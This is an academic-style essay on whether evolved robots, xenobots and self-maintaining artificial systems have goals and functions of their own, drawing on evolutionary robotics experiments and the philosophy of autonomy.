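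Popa grants that breeding involves biological functions but says that people have modified or co-opted them. Breeders start with traits that natural selection has already shaped, whereas an artificial creature has no such traits. She also points out that cattle's effect on human digestion is not a true parallel to breeding, because people bred cattle on purpose but cows did not intend to change human digestion. Explanations of bred traits therefore refer to intentions, as explanations of a machine's behaviour do, while explanations of ordinary co-evolution do not.

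She is right about the asymmetry, but it is not clear why it should matter to the function. Wild grasses scatter their seeds, while the husk of cultivated wheat keeps them together, which makes harvesting easier. Early farmers could have produced this trait unintentionally by sowing the seeds they had managed to gather, and a modern breeder could produce it deliberately. The two plants might be genetically identical, and both would have spread because people could harvest them, so it would be odd if only the accidental one's husk had a biological function of its own.

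Co-option describes the cow, whose ancestors' milk already fed calves, better than it describes Kingma's stranger example, the seedless watermelon. Growers produce it by crossing two parent lines that both have seeds. Seedlessness makes the fruit sterile, so natural selection is unlikely to have favored it for some other use. The trait recurs each year because people enjoy the fruit and know which lines to cross. Growers keep the recipe partly in their memories, which is similar to how a computer keeps a population of genomes in its memory. If the watermelon's seedlessness has a biological function, the reply that breeders only redirect existing functions is incomplete.

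Kingma therefore has the stronger argument about functions, but it helps less with goals. She explicitly leaves open whether non-living artefacts have biological functions. The functions she identifies are also not always good for the individual that has them. A huge milk yield, for example, has helped Holsteins to multiply while wearing out the cow. By the same reasoning, the function of the robot's crossed connection is to get its genome copied by steering towards light. That may well be correct, but a watermelon has no goal of being seedless, and her reasoning does not show that the robot is any different. The ancestors of cows and collies had wants before anyone bred them, so Popa's remark that breeders inherit the work of natural selection does have force, though it applies more to the animals' goals than to the functions of their parts.

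### How much the designer puts in

Designers contribute far more to some evolved robots than to others, and an argument about artificial life as a whole tends to hide this variation. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the fitness functions that experimenters had used, concentrating on work with real robots. They sorted these functions into seven classes by how much knowledge of the solution the designer had to supply in advance.

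| Class of fitness function | What earns a high score | Designer's prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | reproducing known correct outputs, such as a recording of a person doing the task | very high |
| Behavioural | particular movements, such as turning when the front sensors detect something | high |
| Functional incremental | a simple ability at first, then harder ones built on it | moderate to high |
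| Tailored | a mixture, such as reaching the light and also pointing towards it | moderate |
| Environmental incremental | doing the task in surroundings that become more difficult | moderate |
| Competitive | doing better than other robots in the same arena | very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | the final result alone, such as the number of objects delivered to a nest | very low |

An experiment of 1996 by Floreano and Francesco Mondada belongs near the top of the table. They wanted a small wheeled robot to travel round a looping corridor without hitting the walls, and at each moment they scored it by the product

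*v* × (1 − √*d*) × (1 − *s*)

where *v* is the average speed of the two wheels, *d* is the difference between their speeds, and *s* is the strongest reading from any of the distance sensors. The robot scores well if it moves fast, drives straight and keeps away from walls. After fifty generations the best controller could circulate indefinitely without a collision. Evolution found the connection weights, but the policy of driving fast, straight and clear of obstacles was in the formula from the start. Nelson and colleagues say that selection with functions of this class mainly optimises strategies that people designed. A robot that earns points for turning when its front sensors respond, they observe, is not evolving to avoid objects as such. It is learning to turn when its sensors respond. In cases like these, Popa's objection seems right about both the end and the means.

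Further down the table, the hints become subtler. A designer who scores a robot by its final distance from a light still supplies the information that nearer is better, which may be false in a building full of corridors. Even the invented light-seeker ranks only in the middle of the table. Its score, the time spent on a lit patch, resembles one that the survey classes as tailored. That score was the share of a trial that a robot spent in a home area after triggering a light elsewhere.

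An aggregate function contains almost no hints, but experimenters long avoided it for a practical reason. If the task is to find scattered objects and carry them to a nest, every controller in a random population will probably deliver none. Every score is then zero, so the computer has no basis for selection and evolution never starts. Engineers call this the bootstrap problem. One remedy is to begin with a tailored function and switch to scoring only success or failure once some robots can do the task badly. At the time of the survey, behavioural and tailored functions together were by far the most common, so much of the classic work in the field relied on a good deal of guidance from the designer.

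In a 2000 study of box-pushing, the experimenters evolved separate populations under four fitness functions, and the simplest function produced the best controllers. It added up how far the box had moved and subtracted half the robot's final distance from the box. Others specified sensor readings and wheel speeds, so the result suggests that the experimenters' ideas about how to push a box had not helped much.

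As a claim about means, the objection is much weaker towards the bottom of the table. When only the number of objects in the nest counts, the fitness function does not specify how to search, grip or carry. The designer still influences the means by choosing the sensors, motors, arena and starting conditions, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that these might deserve a study of their own. But a robot's body and surroundings constrain its behaviour without prescribing it, and animals do not choose their bodies or surroundings either.

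Popa's objection is about ultimate goals, and it holds in every case, even though nobody wrote the steering rules. A fitness function counts the objects in the nest because somebody wanted them there. Competition reduces the designer's control more than anything else in the table, because each side's improvement makes the other's task harder without anyone changing the fitness function. If one population evolves to chase and another to flee, the pursuers determine which tricks a fleeing robot must evade. Evading those tricks is a sub-goal that no person set, but the experimenter still set the goal of getting away.

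### Xenobots

Popa's own case study has no neural network. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) gave an evolutionary algorithm two kinds of building block, one that contracts and one that does not, and a goal such as covering distance. The algorithm bred simulated bodies, scoring each by how far it moved in ten seconds. After a hundred separate runs, the team discarded designs that were too sensitive to noise or too difficult to build. They then built the remaining designs from skin and heart cells of *Xenopus laevis* frog embryos, shaping them by hand with forceps and a hot wire. The heart muscle pushed these "xenobots" along the bottom of a dish. Six built to one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted, and covered much less ground when the researchers turned them upside down.

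Popa argues that such a creature pursues the scientists' goals, citing the team's description of the procedure, which starts from a desired behaviour. The team also hoped that similar machines would one day deliver drugs or help to clean up the environment. In her view, the xenobot's autonomy therefore amounts to carrying out the scientists' tasks without further help. She adds that its behaviour has no evolutionary history, which is only partly true. Its shape descends from simulated bodies that the computer copied because they moved well, and its cells have an evolutionary history in frogs. The living whole, however, has no history of selection, as *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* also notes of synthetic creatures like these.

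The xenobots did some things their designers had not specified. They swept loose particles into heaps and closed cuts in their own tissue. Kriegman and colleagues observed that one cannot expect such spontaneous behaviour from artificial materials unless the designer explicitly selects for it. Popa regarded such behaviour as the real test. She wrote that if synthetic creatures could perform tasks fully different from those they were designed for, building them might teach something about biological autonomy after all.

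A striking candidate appeared the following year in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021). The team placed twelve xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. These xenobots were plain spheres that swam using cilia, tiny beating hairs on their surface. As they swam they pushed some of the loose cells together, and over five days the larger piles grew into new swimming spheres. No offspring formed without the parents. Nobody had selected the spheres for this ability, and it didn't last. Four of the five trials yielded one generation of offspring and the fifth yielded two. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better shape. It found a C-shaped body, which raised the average number of generations from 1.2 to 3.

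This is weaker evidence of independent goals than the word "replication" suggests. The researchers supplied the loose cells and moved the offspring to fresh dishes, and the heaps were a side effect of swimming. The offspring of the C-shaped parents were spheres again, so the improved shape was not inherited and selection could not build on it across living generations. These results support Popa's earlier warning, in a footnote, that the ability to reproduce would not by itself give artificial creatures selected-effect functions.

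Later xenobots pose a different difficulty for her. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* describes frog cells that assemble themselves into swimming bodies without any sculpting or evolved design. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) put the precursors of nerve cells inside such bodies. The cells grew into active neurons, arranged differently in each body. The resulting "neurobots" tended to be more active than the 48 nerveless bodies in the comparison, and their movements were more complex. The team had not set them a target behaviour, so a neurobot's path through the water was shaped neither by a history of selection nor by a designer's goal.

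Popa infers human goals from the absence of an evolutionary history, but the neurobots show that this doesn't follow. A behaviour may have neither an evolutionary history nor a human goal behind it, and it may have no goal at all. Wandering round a dish is what one would expect of a creature without a goal. *Wetware network-based AI*, a review from January 2026, however, credits xenobots with agency and goal-orientation that come from the growth of tissue rather than from a designed controller. Their ability to heal cuts is perhaps the best evidence for this, but frog skin also heals in frogs, where natural selection explains it.

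Xenobots are a poor stand-in for evolved controllers because they are alive and have no ancestors of their own kind, whereas an evolved controller has hundreds of generations of them.

### Agency at second hand

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach Popa's conclusion from biology. They argue that when machines appear to be agents, the agency comes from outside them and reflects that of the people who made them. An organism, by contrast, comes from earlier organisms, has to keep itself alive, and cannot be separated from the particular materials it is made of. They conclude that cells are the simplest agents. This puts the boundary in a different place from Popa's. Xenobots consist of living cells, so at least their parts would count as agents, whereas a wheeled robot with an evolved network would not, however little its designer had specified.

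Both papers are also concerned with responsibility. Soto and Sonnenschein attribute any harm that artificial intelligence does to its designers and users, and Popa wants human interests to stay visible in ethical debates about artificial life. These concerns would apply even if the machine's goals were its own, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog acted on its own goals.

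Soto and Sonnenschein raise a deeper problem when they ask who would evaluate the success of a machine's actions. The agency is extrinsic if the creator does and intrinsic if the machine does. While a robot is being bred, the computer evaluates it by the experimenter's criterion. Once the breeding is over, there may be no evaluator left. Suppose the experimenter loses interest in light. The robot still drives to the lit patch, but its behaviour no longer serves anything the experimenter wants, so it is odd to call it an extension of that person's agency. Yet nothing in the robot's two weights registers arrival as a success or darkness as a failure. A letter also continues to its address after the sender has changed their mind, without having a goal of its own. Soto and Sonnenschein tie an organism's standards of success to its need to stay alive. An animal that fails to find food will starve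 whether or not anyone is evaluating it.

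## The case that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some philosophers and roboticists generalise from the starving animal and hold that a goal is a system's own when the system's continued existence depends on meeting it. On this view, neither a designer's intentions nor a history of selection settles whose goal it is. The lion that formed by chance in a swamp has no ancestors, but hunting is her own goal because she will starve if she catches nothing. Seeking light is not the robot's own goal, even after two hundred generations of selection, because the robot could sit in the dark for a year without coming to harm.

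"Continued existence" can mean anything from staying in working order to making one's own parts, so the view has weaker and stronger versions. A robot has a fair chance of meeting the requirements of the weaker ones.

### Owning a goal without choosing it

Roboticists usually use "autonomy" to mean independent operation, while philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2005) wanted to bring the two groups together and proposed that both work on the question of what makes a goal one's own. A goal can be one's own without being chosen, as when a hungry person wants to eat without having chosen to be hungry.

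Haselager argued that goals of one's own depend on the body and the constant effort to keep it stable, known as homeostasis. A human body holds its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, partly through shivering and hunger. A robot likewise owns its goals when they arise from an "ongoing attempt, sustained by both the body and the control system". A 2007 summary on the blog *Institutional Robotics* gives the example of a robot that regulates its own energy level. Such a robot in some way pursues a goal of its own, although it is not free to ignore that goal. Haselager also saw value in breeding the controller, because the programmer then steps back from designing the behaviour. Breeding the body along with the controller would go further, as would adding self-production to homeostasis.

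On this account, a goal is a robot's own when it serves the robot's self-maintenance. Breeding helps but is not required. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is regulating its energy, so it has a goal of its own even if a programmer wrote the whole routine. The bred light-seeker has no such goal because it regulates nothing, although it is the only one of the two that passes Bird and Stokes's test of behaviour that no programmer imposed. Cleaning remains the householder's goal, because clean floors do not help keep the vacuum cleaner's battery charged.

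Regulation of this kind is very common, so it is a doubtful test of whether a system's goals are its own. A laptop turns on its fan when its processor gets hot, and without the fan the processor would shut down. The laptop's body and controller together keep a vital quantity within limits, yet hardly anyone would say it wants to stay cool. Haselager could accept that the laptop has one very small goal of its own. Others who share his approach require more than regulation.

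### Constitutive autonomy

The laptop regulates itself but does not make itself. Making oneself is the core of constitutive autonomy, which Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define by three properties of a system composed of several processes:

- operational closure: every process in the system depends on at least one other process in it, though it may need outside conditions as well;
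- self-distinction: these dependences, rather than an observer's decision, determine what belongs to the system, and the system's own activity keeps it distinct;
- precariousness: each process would tend to run down without the rest of the system, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same.

Some sets of chemical reactions form a cycle in which each reaction produces something that another one needs. Which reactions belong to the cycle does not depend on a chemist's judgment. A laptop's fan, processor and case do not renew one another, and they will last for years with the power off.

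Di Paolo and Iizuka think self-maintenance matters for goals because a system that cannot rebuild itself can follow only the rules in its design. It may learn and adapt, but it will eventually reach a limit that its designer set on how far it can change. Organisms have limits too, but they partly produce those limits through their own activity. Artificial autonomy is not a contradiction, though, because a designer could supply suitable materials and conditions and let the system form itself.

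Self-maintenance may still be too weak a requirement. A candle flame's heat melts the wax that the flame burns, and restores the upward flow of air when a small puff disturbs the flame. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, deny that the flame is autonomous, because it merely reacts and cannot select what to do. A cell has special machinery for managing exchanges with its surroundings. It spends energy pumping ions across its membrane, without which it could take in too much water and burst. Metabolism builds the pumps, which in turn keep it going. Moreno et al. conclude that autonomy needs both the processes that make the system and those that control its dealings with the environment.

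They also define a part's function as its contribution to keeping the whole system going. The heart's function is to pump blood because the body that nourishes it would die without circulation, regardless of what ancestral hearts did. This definition resembles the causal-role account, but it counts only contributions to the system's own survival. Whether a part has failed therefore depends on neither an observer's interests nor a history of selection.

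Most evolved robots do badly by that standard. Moreno and colleagues complain that artificial evolution has generally optimised a system for a single, externally defined function, and that the resulting behaviour had no connection with internal conditions the system needed to maintain. Unlike Popa, they do not treat a human origin as a lasting handicap. They write that if people created a truly autonomous system, its being alive would matter more than its being artificial.

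### Behaviour without metabolism

Ordinary robots do not grow their own circuits, so they can be autonomous only if autonomous behaviour does not require metabolism in the controller. In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, Barandiaran argues that it does not, starting from why animals have nervous systems. Metabolic reactions are too slow to steer a large body through quick movements. A nervous system can do so because metabolism builds and feeds the neurons without determining their activity from moment to moment. An animal can sense from hunger that things are going badly, but not which way to turn.

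A researcher can therefore study behaviour without modelling the chemistry, provided that the model includes a substitute for it. Barandiaran uses "essential variables", the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for quantities, such as blood sugar, that must stay within certain bounds for an organism to survive. The agent receives signals about these variables but can control them only by acting on its surroundings. It is autonomous if it keeps them within bounds by adjusting its own behaviour. Care from a parent that keeps a young animal alive does not count towards the animal's autonomy. The more an agent can restructure its behaviour in response to the signals, the more autonomous it is.

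Barandiaran denies that functions come from evolutionary history. On his account, a behaviour has a function if it helps to keep the essential variables within bounds. He still recommends artificial evolution as a research tool, with fitness functions that score the essential variables themselves. In a controller evolved that way, his account and the selected-effect account would usually assign the same functions, because the effect that now keeps the agent viable would also be the one that made the behaviour spread through the population.

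However, an essential variable in a simulation is only a number, with bounds set by a programmer. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, object to a similar shortcut in a robot that Domenico Parisi described. Its controller had two inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. These inputs affected the robot's behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke regard talk of its desire to drink as metaphor at best. Swapping the two labels would change nothing in the robot. They also recall the philosopher Hans Jonas's example of a target-seeking torpedo, which has sensors, motors and feedback between them. Jonas asked whether it also has an identity to which a purpose could belong.

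Froese and Ziemke propose two design principles for building a system with goals of its own. The system must be able to generate its own identity, which is constitutive autonomy, and to regulate its interactions with the world in relation to what keeps it viable, which they call adaptivity. Without adaptivity, a self-producing system might persist until conditions killed it, never responding to approaching danger. A system that had adaptivity but lacked constitutive autonomy might respond to every danger on a list that its designer had written.

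### An agent that gives itself instructions

If autonomy means setting one's own goals, an obvious way to make a machine autonomous is to build in a part that sets them. Di Paolo and Iizuka did this in a simulation because they expected the result to be unsatisfactory.

Di Paolo and Iizuka adapted an experiment by Randall Beer, in which a simulated agent moves left and right while shapes fall towards it. Beer's agent evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. They added an input that the experimenter could set to 0 for this task or to 1 to reverse it. The agent saw through a fan of rays, each of which registered only whether a shape crossed it. Controllers evolved better if one of their neurons could widen or narrow the fan. The best agents performed either task on demand more than 85% of the time, over a fairly wide range of sizes.

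At this stage the experimenter was choosing the goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka then designed a two-neuron circuit by hand and connected it to the input the experimenter had been setting. The circuit oscillated when nothing was in view. When a shape appeared, it settled at a high or a low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now caught some circles and dodged others, and did the same with diamonds. They remark that an observer could call this "capricious". The agent's choice depended both on its internal state and on when and where the shape fell.

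They had deliberately made the choice depend on both factors. An agent that simply responds to its surroundings is controlled from outside, but they argue that an agent commanded by one of its own parts is also controlled, only from within. They object that their own agent has this problem, because its two-neuron circuit could sit in another room and send its signal by remote control, and the agent would behave the same way. The circuit has merely taken over the switch from the experimenter. It and the rest of the agent count as one agent only because the designer habitually draws the boundary around both. Spreading the switch across the whole network would hide the problem without removing it. They conclude that autonomy concerns how a system is organised rather than what it does, so it is not another function for a controller to perform.

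The remote-control argument is weaker than it seems. If a surgeon moved the part of a person's brain that regulates hunger into another room and connected it by radio, the person's hunger would still be their own, so the part's location cannot be what matters. A better objection is that nothing in the agent depends on which shape it catches. Its circuit will go on oscillating even if it misses every circle and every diamond. But if the person stops eating, the part in the other room will eventually die along with the rest of them, provided that the same blood supplies both.

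The experiment is also weaker evidence about evolved goals than its setting suggests, because only the shape-catching network evolved, not the switch. Di Paolo and Iizuka would presumably object to an evolved switch too, since their objection does not depend on who designed it. They preferred another model, in which an agent developed temporary preferences for one of two lights and its connections changed whenever its neural activity left certain bounds. They did not call that agent autonomous either, partly because the bounds were fixed and arbitrary.

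### Breeding a system that constitutes itself

Evolving a constitutively autonomous system looks impossible, since the experimenter chooses the units that the algorithm scores. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, suggest avoiding this problem by treating the things experimenters breed as components rather than agents. Selection could then favour components from which something else might form, and experimenters could look for an individual in whatever forms.

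They tried the idea on a simulation originally built to study social interaction. Two components with identical three-neuron networks moved along an endless line, facing opposite ways. Each had a single on/off sensor, which came on when their centres were less than 20 units apart but gave no information about the other's speed or direction. The score depended on how far from their starting positions they made contact. To do well, they had to find each other, settle on a direction and travel together. A simple rule such as "always go left" would have failed because the components faced opposite ways and would have moved in opposite directions. Evolution ran for 5,000 generations with a population of 40 candidate solutions.

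The successful pairs travelled together in a series of small oscillations. Froese and Di Paolo explain these by two resting states in the network of the component they analysed. Out of contact, the network tended towards a state that slowed the component's movement to the right, so the partner met it again. During contact, the network tended towards a state that sped this movement up. The contact always changed before the network could reach either state.

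To test whether the pair formed a real unit, the researchers recorded one component's movements in a successful trial, then restarted the trial from the same position with the recording in place of that component. After some initial contact, the components passed each other and moved apart for the rest of the trial. Noise in the simulation probably kept the live component from repeating its earlier path exactly, and the recording could not adjust to the difference. The joint movement therefore depended on each component responding to the other.

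Froese and Di Paolo compared this result with Varela's wider definition of autonomy, which requires that processes depend on each other and form a recognisable unit. If the processes are the oscillations, the pair meets the first condition, since neither component oscillates alone. It fails the second, because the line contains nothing else that the pair as a whole could interact with or distinguish itself from, and it is unclear that moving along the line makes any difference to its identity. For the same reason, the pair fails Barandiaran and Moreno's requirement that an agent's interactions with its surroundings help to maintain it. The model also left out matter and energy, so it could not meet the demand for metabolism.

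Froese and Di Paolo suggest adding other objects to give the pair something to deal with. An improved model could perhaps meet the remaining conditions, but the autonomous individual in it would be the pattern of movement rather than either robot. A waltz also depends on two people responding to each other and ends when one stops. Both dancers remain, and the waltz's dependence on their steps does not determine what either dancer wants.

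### Metabolism or habit

The failure would matter less if autonomy did not have to resemble life so closely. Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, agrees that critics of robotics have identified real differences between robots and organisms, but thinks they go too far in making metabolism essential to agency, because they generalise from the agents we know to all possible agents. Until the twentieth century, only living things could play chess, but we now know that chess does not require metabolism.

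Defenders of the requirement argue that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, so some outcomes are good or bad for them. This is a reason to require precariousness, but metabolism may be only the most familiar way of being precarious. Di Paolo and Iizuka worded their definition so that other kinds of system could meet it, though they leave open whether such systems could exist without a self-made physical body underneath.

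The most developed alternative is a system of habits. A footpath lasts because people walk on it, and people walk on it because it is there. A habit can sustain itself in a similar way if using it strengthens the neural connections that produce it and disuse weakens them. Barandiaran credits Di Paolo with suggesting that such habits are the origin of intentional behaviour, because the need to survive leaves most of an animal's behaviour undetermined. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities over and above the organism. Some roboticists have since proposed building robots in which patterns of sensing and moving organise themselves into self-sustaining networks. These networks would give the robot its norms and goals, much as metabolism does for living things.

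This proposal makes demands that typical evolved controllers do not meet. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a goal-directed action to begin in relation to its goal, adjust to disturbances on the way, and end properly. The agent might recognise success and move on, persist because it has not yet succeeded, or give up. Evolved robots often adjust very well but have no proper ending. Di Paolo and Iizuka compare them to moths round a flame, because they stay near their targets long after reaching them. Selection has rewarded them for reaching the target reliably but has not produced any behaviour to follow. The invented light-seeker also lacks habits in the required sense, because its two weights stay the same however often it drives towards light.

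A habit can also sustain itself without benefiting the person who has it. Nail-biting persists through repetition, though many people who do it would like to stop. If depending on its own repetition were enough to give a pattern a goal, the goal would belong to the nail-biting rather than the person. Supporters can answer that goals belong to a whole network of habits, in which one habit may obstruct others. A robot would then need many habits that support and constrain one another, and a single reliable behaviour would not be enough, whether it was evolved or programmed.

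### A robot that must recharge

Experimenters have evolved controllers that return a robot to a charging area before its battery runs out. Such a robot seems to be the simplest machine that has to meet a goal to keep running, and the theories disagree about whether that goal is its own.

| Version | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haselager | yes, for the goal of keeping charged | regulating energy is his own example |
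| Barandiaran | only partly | charge could serve as an essential variable, but he says that adding energy constraints to a robot's task is not enough |
| Moreno and colleagues | no | electricity keeps the robot moving but does not make or repair its parts |
| Froese and Ziemke | no | the robot may regulate its charge, but it does not generate its own identity |
| Di Paolo, if habits count | not because of the battery | returning to the charger would have to be part of a self-sustaining pattern |

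Much of the disagreement concerns what happens when a system runs out of energy. An animal that starves to death decays, and food can't revive it. A robot with a flat battery stops working but stays intact, and someone can recharge it a month later. The robot's existence doesn't depend on its energy supply, which is close to the reason Froese and colleagues gave for denying that existing robots have constitutive autonomy.

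An engineer could easily change this by storing the controller's weights only in memory that goes blank when the power fails, with no copy elsewhere. A flat battery would then destroy the controller permanently. If continued existence is all that counts, changing the memory chip has given the robot a goal of its own. That is hard to believe, which helps to explain why the stronger versions require a system to produce itself as well as depend on something. The change is still not trivial, because the robot can now fail in a way that makes a permanent difference to it, whether or not anyone is watching.

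Bolting a solar panel to the light-seeking robot raises a similar difficulty. The lit patch would start to keep the robot running, although the robot's two weights and their history would be unchanged. On the weakest reading of the self-maintenance view, the goal would then become the robot's instead of the experimenter's. Haselager's wording does not support this, because he requires the controller to take part in maintaining the body. The robot cannot sense its charge and would drive to the light in the same way with a full battery. To qualify, it would need a connection from the battery to the controller, and the controller would have to use it to stay in working order.

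*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* asks of intelligent machines "whose goals?" and proposes that a machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as organisms do. Writing "preserve yourself" into a program would not be enough, because it would be one more instruction from the designer, with the same problem as the inputs labelled hunger and thirst. The robot's behaviour and its condition would have to depend on each other.

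People who disagree about the recharging robot can still agree about how it works, and all of them could predict its movements from its wiring, its charge and the position of the charger. DiFrisco and Gawne's doubt about agency in organisms applies here too. They think that evolved feedback mechanisms already explain what organisms do, and that the concept of agency has not helped experimental research. If agency adds nothing to explaining a bacterium's behaviour, it is unlikely to add much to explaining a robot's.

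Part of the self-maintenance theory survives this criticism. Whether a pattern depends on the mutual responses of its parts is a factual question, and the playback test settled it for the two components on the line. It is harder to test the further claim that a system organised in this way owns its goals. Haselager, and Froese and Ziemke, ask what would make an outcome a success or a failure for the system, and a complete account of the mechanism might not answer that. Natural selection provides one answer for ordinary lions, because their ancestors survived by hunting. The lion from the swamp has the same feedback mechanisms and would also die if she failed to hunt, but natural selection provides no answer for her because she has no ancestors.

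## Do evolved controllers acquire functions that nobody specified?

Calling an evolved behaviour unspecified can mean several things. Suppose a robot earns fitness for the time it spends on a lit patch of floor. It might reach the patch by driving backwards, which nobody expected. This would be a new means to the rewarded end. It might visit a charger first, because it would score nothing with a flat battery. Charging would then be a sub-goal, which raises the score but is not part of the fitness function. Or the robot might come to seek the lamp's warmth, and keep seeking warmth beside a radiator in the dark, where it scores nothing. This would be a new end, because it no longer serves the selection criterion (whatever the fitness function in fact rewards).

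A new end would be the best evidence that a robot had goals independent of its designer's. The experiments have produced many new means and at least one well-tested sub-goal. The closest case to a new end is a robot that kept approaching a lamp after the experimenters had moved the lamp away from the charger, but it is doubtful whether that counts.

### New means to the rewarded end

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built real counterparts of the invented light-seeker, robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They evolved the strengths of the connections between the sensors and the wheels to see whether evolution would produce Braitenberg's crossed circuit. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that the robots reached the light, but often in odd ways. Some backed into it, and others spun in loops that drifted towards it.

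Watson and Ficici found two reasons for the spinning. First, many more combinations of weights produce spinning than produce Braitenberg's delicate steering, so random mutation was more likely to produce it. Second, spinning worked better. It still reached the light at high motor speeds, where the classical circuit could not correct its course quickly enough, and the robots got stuck in corners less often. Only these performance advantages could give spinning a selected-effect function. If spinning had merely been easy to find, its popularity would have reflected how the genome encoded the weights.

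Antoine Cully and colleagues were similarly surprised by a simulated six-legged robot. They wanted many different gaits, so that a damaged robot could switch to one that still worked, and they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed no gait could exist for the combination in which no foot touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

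Both stories come from a collection of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions for being surprising. The two stories show that new means occur, but not how often.

### What the drawing robots drew

The Sussex drawing robots were a good place to look for new means because their fitness functions did not describe a drawing. The team evolved the first controllers in simulation. Six distance sensors and a line detector fed directly into six motor neurons, arranged in three pairs, one each for the left wheel, the right wheel and the pen. The more active neuron in each pair controlled that part. The fitness function rewarded moving the pen in response to the line detector, and the trial ended if the robot hit a wall.

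Robots of moderate fitness followed a wall to a corner, then moved back and forth over a mark, operating the pen as they crossed it. According to Bird and colleagues, the fittest robots drove once around the arena with the pen down, drawing a continuous line along the walls. On the second lap, they raised and lowered the pen, making marks beside that line. When the team added a reward for covering the whole arena, the robots turned away from the walls and marked the middle as well.

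The sensors fed straight into the motor neurons, so the controller had no obvious way to remember which lap it was on. The same fixed reactions could have produced a line on a clean floor and separate marks on a floor that already had a line, even though drawing the line on the first lap looks like a sub-goal in preparation for the second. The line may still have helped the robot to score, and erasing it between laps would be a simple way to test this.

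In later experiments, small discs of simulated "food" lay scattered over part of the arena. A robot scored once for each disc its line crossed. It used energy only while the pen was down, and a trial ended after a minute or when the energy ran out. The controllers were now networks of 20 or 40 fully connected neurons.

With 40 neurons, the fittest robots drew sweeping curves that alternated in direction and fanned out like the segments of an orange. The gap between the curves was slightly wider than a disc, so the robot covered the ground without wasting energy on discs it had already crossed. With 20 neurons, robots usually drew loops and produced the orange-segment pattern only about 30 per cent of the time. When the team gave the simulated motors inertia and momentum, the larger networks drew circles and the smaller ones drew spirals.

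A single fitness function therefore led to several kinds of drawing, depending on the size of the network and the physics of the motors. Each was a new way to cover the ground. The spacing of the curves probably had a function, since it saved energy. It seems less likely that drawing orange segments instead of spirals served a function.

Nobody at Sussex had asked for orange segments, but Boden leaves open whether such drawings could be free of Paul Brown's personal signature. After forty years as a professional artist, Brown could not say what his signature consisted of, so he could not simply write a fitness function that excluded it. Boden calls the fitness function the project's "Achilles' heel". It has to favour drawings that people find acceptable. If features with wide natural appeal, such as shininess or perhaps fractals, are enough, Brown's signature may disappear from the drawings.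 But a human judgment would remain in them, "functioning as the hand of a generic human being". If the function needs richer criteria, Brown is likely to build in his preferences, because many are too deeply entrenched for him to notice.

Boden also suggests that a robot could develop something like a signature. Suppose a mutation in a motor circuit adds a flick to the end of every line. The robot's descendants could inherit the flick as long as it did not lower their fitness, and it would distinguish their drawings from those of their cousins. Nobody would have specified the flick, but on the selected-effect account it would have no function, because it would have spread alongside useful parts of the controller without contributing to fitness.

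### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, an engineer, wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he wanted a circuit without one. He connected ten transistors to a board of about 1,500 programmable switches, and the genome determined which switches were on. A computer tested each circuit in hardware instead of simulating it.

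Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a reward for oscillation alone gave selection nothing to work with. To get evolution started, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a fitness function of this form:

fitness = *a* + *k* × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

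Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a scaling constant, *f* is the average frequency and *T* is the target of 25,000 cycles per second. The ratio compares the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two milliseconds, so it approaches 1 when the frequency is steady. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals *T*. Below 60 cycles per second the score depended only on *a*, which prevented mains hum from being scored as an oscillation.

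Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, although their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals held steady just long enough for the circuits to pass the test. Metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and the open switch they led to gave the circuit the very high input resistance it needed to pick up such faint signals. The output voltage of many of the circuits that did not oscillate also rose when someone brought a hand close.

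A sensor determines which distinctions a device can make in its surroundings. Peter Cariani, who studied how organisms and machines acquire their senses, argued that a device becomes more epistemically autonomous the more it determines those distinctions itself (Cariani, 1998). *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, describes his classification of devices. The least adaptive have fixed sensors, fixed actions and fixed links between them. Those that learn can change the links. The most adaptive can build new ways of acting or new sensors, which let them make distinctions they could not make before.

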